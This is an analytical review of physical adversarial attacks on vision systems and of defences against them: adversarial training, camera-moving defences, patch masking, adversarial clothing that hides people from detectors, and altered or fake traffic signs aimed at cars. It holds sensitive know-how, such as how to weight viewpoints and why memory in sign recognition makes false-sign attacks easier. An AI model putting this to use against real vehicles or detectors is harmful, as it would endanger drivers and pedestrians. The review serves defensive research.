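- Allowing a larger change doesn't raise the success rate.

The third sign is less reliable for solid objects. A texture can't change the background or the outline, so an attack through the texture alone may succeed less than 100% of the time even when nothing is wrong with the gradient.

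### Adversarial training

Adversarial training teaches a classifier with altered pictures that carry their correct labels. In the standard version, the program looks for the classifier settings $\theta$ that solve

$$\min_\theta \ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} \ell(x+\delta,\, y;\, \theta)\Big]$$

The loss $\ell$ is large when the classifier gives the true label $y$ a low probability. For each training picture, the program finds the small change $\delta$ that increases the loss the most, then adjusts the classifier's parameters $\theta$ so that it labels the changed picture correctly.

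Adversarial training held up best in the 2018 tests. On CIFAR-10, with pixel values changed by up to 0.031 on a scale of 0 to 1, an adversarially trained classifier kept 47% accuracy, while the defences that relied on blocked gradients kept between 0% and 9%. However, the attack used in training has to be strong. One team combined adversarial training with a new way of encoding pixel values and trained against a weaker attack. They reported 80% accuracy, which Athalye, Carlini and Wagner reduced to 30%, well below what adversarial training achieves without the encoding.

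The inner search in the formula covers only pictures in which no value moves by more than $\epsilon$, so the training leaves out larger changes. The three-cell texture that succeeded in both views changed two of its cells by 0.3, about ten times the limit in those tests. Someone making a texture can recolour whole patches by that much and people will still recognise the object, but the classifier's training will have included nothing like it.

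Even so, the training can help against a texture made for a different model. In *A Single Set of Adversarial Clothes Breaks Multiple Defense Methods*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tried to hide people from the detector Faster R-CNN with printed shirts and trousers. Clothes optimised on the ordinary detector hid the wearer from it in 96.1% of video frames. The same clothes hid the wearer in only 5.5% of frames from a version trained against pixel changes of at most 4 on the 0–255 scale. But a new set of clothes optimised on the trained detector hid the wearer from it in 76.6% of frames. The low rate is encouraging for chosen labels too, because the test would also have counted the attack as successful if the detector had labelled the person as something else. The high rate shows only that the detector missed the person, not that clothes can force a chosen label.

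A defender could instead train on rendered objects, replacing the small change $\delta$ with a new texture $T'$ and averaging over views:

$$\min_\theta \ \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{T'} \ \mathbb{E}_v\big[\ell(r_v(T'),\, y;\, \theta)\big]\Big]$$

Adversarial training against these objects would take a lot of computation, because each inner search is a full attack like the one used to make the turtle. With 40 views per step and 300 steps, the program would have to process 12,000 altered pictures to produce one training texture.

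Training on flat adversarial patches takes less computation. Yang, Wu and colleagues (2025) tested it in *Reinforced Embodied Active Defense* on pictures of scanned 3D objects. Adversarial patches painted into the objects' textures fooled the ordinary classifier 96.2% of the time and the patch-trained one 7.3% of the time. An adaptive attack fooled the patch-trained classifier 59.8% of the time. The training patches had the same relative size as the test patches, which probably helped the defense. The same kind of training barely worked in the paper's face recognition tests, where the attacker wanted the system to mistake one person for another. Attacks with full access to the model still succeeded at least 89.9% of the time, and accuracy on unaltered faces fell from 88.9% to 79.6%.

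### Moving the camera

Yang and colleagues' own defence, REIN-EAD, controls a camera and takes further views of an object before it settles on a label. One network combines each new picture with a memory of the earlier ones and gives a label. A second network decides how far to turn the camera next. The system takes up to 16 steps, and after step $t$ the second network receives the reward

$$r_t = \mathcal{L}_{t-1} - 0.95\,\mathcal{L}_t$$

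where $\mathcal{L}_t$ is the loss of the current answer. If a new view brings the loss down from 3.0 to 2.0, the reward is 1.1. When the program adds up the rewards, discounting each later one by a further 5%, the intermediate losses cancel and only the first and last remain. The camera can therefore pass through an unhelpful view to reach a better one. An earlier version of the system chose each view for its immediate benefit and often went back to places it had already seen.

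The main test on objects used 1,192 scanned items in 176 classes. The adversarial patch covered 20% of the box around the object as seen from the front, and any wrong label counted as a successful attack. The table compares a patch optimised over many viewpoints with an attack adapted to each defence.

| Defence | Accuracy, no attack | Patch made for many views | Adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
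| None | 88.2% | 96.2% | 100% |
| JPEG compression | 83.2% | 94.8% | 100% |
| Masking the patch (PatchZero) | 88.0% | 7.5% | 80.7% |
| Masking the patch (SAC) | 88.0% | 10.5% | 57.0% |
| Cleaning the picture (DIFFender) | 80.2% | 61.4% | 45.1% |
| Training on patches (DOA) | 87.3% | 7.3% | 59.8% |
| Moving the camera (REIN-EAD) | 88.9% | 4.3% | 29.0% |

REIN-EAD did best in every column. The adaptive attack on DIFFender, one of its rivals, did worse than the ordinary attack. An attacker who knows the defence could always use the ordinary attack instead, so the adaptive figure for DIFFender is too low.

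The figure of 29.0% for REIN-EAD may also be too low. Ideally, an attacker would follow the gradient through all 16 steps, but Yang and colleagues ran out of computer memory when they tried. Instead they used EOT again, optimising the patch for the average over random camera paths within the permitted range. For face recognition, they were able to follow the gradient through a four-step version of the earlier system, but that attack was slightly weaker than the one with random paths. They suggest that the gradient became too small or too large as it passed through the steps. If so, the attack was weakened by a blocked gradient, the same kind of problem that made earlier defences look strong.

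The face tests also come closer to forcing a chosen label, since impersonation requires a match with one particular person. With an adversarial patch covering 8% of the picture, the strongest attack succeeded every time on the undefended system and 7.4% of the time on REIN-EAD. The test also included simpler ways of using several views. When the camera moved at random and an ordinary model pooled the pictures, a patch made for a single picture succeeded only 4.2% of the time, but one made to work across a range of viewpoints succeeded 76.8% of the time. Adding the network that learns to combine views lowered this to 30.8%, and letting the second network choose the views lowered it to 11.3%. Collecting more views therefore did little on its own against an attack built for many views, and most of the improvement came from learning how to combine them.

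Such a system might gain less against the turtle than against a patch. A patch that covers a fifth of the front leaves plenty of unaltered surface for the camera to find, whereas the turtle has adversarial colours all over, optimised for any rotation. At the printed objects' rates of correct labels, 2% for the turtle and 10% for the baseball, the chance of at least one correct label in 16 independent views would be about 28% and 81%, and the system would still have to give that view more weight than the others. Yang and colleagues describe one case in which moving the camera failed even against a patch. When the patch covered the face of a green doll, REIN-EAD classified the doll as broccoli however it moved the camera.

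Extra views could also help by showing an object's shape, since the turtle is still shaped like a turtle. A network that had learned to rely on shape across views might resist a texture attack. REIN-EAD's training did less to encourage this, because the training objects kept much of their original surface.

### Masking suspicious regions

PatchZero and SAC look for the part of the picture that seems adversarial and remove it before the classifier or detector runs. Related defences weaken areas with sharp colour changes or limit unusually strong signals inside the network. All depend on the adversarial part standing out from the rest.

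Zhang and colleagues suspected that this would fail for large patterns. They first tested a flat patch on pictures of people. At the patch's usual size, a defence called FNC, which limits strong internal signals, kept the detector's average precision above 53%, compared with 37.3% without it. When they made the patch 1.5 times as wide and adapted it to the defence, FNC no longer made a significant difference.

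They then tried clothes, which cover most of the body and look less odd than a huge placard. They rendered a clothed figure from many angles and optimised one texture against three detectors at once: the ordinary Faster R-CNN, the adversarially trained one and the one with FNC. They had the pattern printed on cloth and made into a shirt and trousers, and filmed two people turning around in them. The attack succeeded in a frame if the detector did not report a person in the right place with more than 50% confidence.

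| Defence | Method | Clothes made for the ordinary detector | Clothes made for three detectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 96.1% | 96.1% |
| AT | Trains on small pixel changes | 5.5% | 64.8% |
| IDBD | Filters out areas of irregular detail | 25.0% | 69.5% |
| LGS | Weakens sharp colour changes | 28.1% | 82.8% |
| UDF | Adds a trained frame to the picture | 72.7% | 81.3% |
| Jedi | Finds irregular detail and paints over it | 78.9% | 87.5% |
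| APE | Limits odd signals in suspicious areas | 92.2% | 94.5% |
| FNC | Limits strong signals everywhere | 95.3% | 98.4% |
| SAC | Finds patches with a trained network | 96.1% | 96.1% |
| NAPGuard | Finds patches with a trained network | 96.1% | 96.1% |

One set of clothes beat all nine defences in most frames, although the researchers had optimised it against only two of them. SAC and NAPGuard scored exactly the same as the undefended detector on these clothes and on two other sets. Their networks were trained to find patches, and apparently they never detected the clothing as one. Jedi had the highest average precision of the nine on this texture in simulation, but four other defences beat it on the printed clothes.

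The rates are based on very few subjects. They are all multiples of 1/128, so they probably come from 128 frames of two people. The defences worked best when the wearer stood sideways and showed the camera less of the pattern, but the clothes succeeded against every defence more than 80% of the time when seen from the front.

These were person detectors, and the attacker wanted them to miss the person. A defence that masks the whole outfit can cause the same failure. In simulation, adding SAC cut the detector's average precision on people in randomly patterned clothes from 88.5% to 48.5%, presumably because it masked harmless clothing. Masking works better against an attacker who wants a turtle labelled "rifle", because it removes the colours that produce the label. The system would then fail to recognise the turtle, but it wouldn't report a gun. A defence that fails against adversarial clothes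 might therefore still be useful where false alarms are the main danger, provided that it finds the pattern.

### What a car does with a wrong answer

Driving systems use software called a tracker to follow objects across frames and a planner to determine when to brake, so they don't act on single frames. In *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023) tested whether published attacks on stop signs would make a car run the sign. They printed the altered signs, filmed them from the driving lane at distances from 45 m down to 4 m, and measured how often each of four detectors found them. They then deleted detections at random in a driving simulator to match those rates.

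The most effective attack hid the sign in 71.2% of frames, averaged over distance, but none of the five combinations of attack and detector caused a violation at 25, 30 or 35 mph. The attacks worked mainly from far away, and the tracker picked up the sign before the car had to start braking. At 30 mph, the car has to start braking about 15 m from the sign. Between 15 and 20 m, one detector still found the sign altered to fool it in 90.4% of frames.

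The simulation may somewhat understate how often a tracker would drop a sign. If a detector has an independent 60% chance of missing the sign in each frame, the chance of six misses in a row, enough to make one of the tested trackers drop it, is about 5%. Real misses tend to come in runs, which would make long gaps more common.

Wang and colleagues found that the attacks had used the wrong range of views. Earlier researchers had drawn the sign's size in the picture uniformly. A car at constant speed records the same number of frames for every metre of road, and the sign's size $s$ is proportional to one over the distance, so the correct weights are

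$$p(s) \propto \frac{1}{s^2}$$

A sign 50 pixels wide should count four times as much as one 100 pixels wide. A second correction limited the optimisation to distances at which a missed sign could still change what the car did. With both corrections, the violation rate rose by about 70 percentage points on average, and in one case from 0% to 100%. A failed attack on the whole system may therefore reflect the attacker's choice of views more than the system's safety. The result for stop signs didn't extend to people. An earlier adversarial T-shirt already caused simulated collisions in about 47% of runs without the corrections.

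The same researchers, joined by Shaoyuan Xie, then tested real cars in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2024). They drove four popular car models from 2023 and 2024 past altered stop and speed-limit signs. They couldn't inspect the cars' software, so they computed the alterations on public detectors. Only 2 of the 30 combinations of attack, detector, sign and car hid the sign, both on one car's stop-sign function, and those two worked in all three runs. The original papers had reported an average transfer rate of 51.6%.

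They suggest that memory may be a major reason. In three of the four cars, once the system had detected a sign for one second, it kept the sign in memory even when the researchers removed it for a minute, and cleared it only when the car drove past the spot. Memory can't explain the whole result, though, because the only car that the attacks fooled had this memory and the only car without it resisted them all. Poor transfer from the public detectors probably explains much of the result.

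This kind of memory has opposite effects on hiding a sign and on showing a false one. Suppose the system has $n$ independent chances to detect something, and the attack works on each with probability $p$. To hide a sign, the attack has to work every time. To show a false one, it has to work only once:

$$P(\text{hide}) = p^n, \qquad P(\text{show}) = 1-(1-p)^n$$

If a system remembers any single detection and an attack succeeds in each of five views independently with probability $p = 0.5$, the attacker can hide a real sign 3% of the time and make the system report a false one 97% of the time. The attacker chooses the false sign's label, so a design that protects against missed signs makes this kind of targeted attack easier. At the projector attack's targeted rate of 32%, such a system would give the attacker's label 85% of the time over five views, compared with 19% under a majority vote.

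A later study did try to make real cars detect false signs. In *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025) used an image generator to design pictures that people see as logos or graffiti but detectors read as a chosen road sign. The attack succeeded 97% of the time on the commercial systems of two leading car brands, tested with two types of sign. In a driving simulator, it caused unnecessary emergency stops in every run, while the earlier attacks they compared it with caused none.

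This is strong evidence that a printed pattern can force a chosen answer from a system whose workings the attacker can't see. The difference from the 2024 result is consistent with the memory calculation, but the attack method was also new, so the two tests don't show which mattered more. The task was also easier than the turtle's, because the prints were flat and Ma and colleagues could choose what they looked like, as long as people didn't take them for road signs. That last condition needs checking, because 68% of participants in their user study recognised an earlier method's patterns as real signs.

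In the 2023 study, Wang and colleagues suggested comparing the camera's result with a laser scanner's, though they didn't consider this a complete defence. A laser scan mainly records shape, so to fool this check with an object like the turtle, an attacker would have to alter its shape as well as its colours. That may not be very hard, given that the plain sphere hid cars from laser-based detectors.
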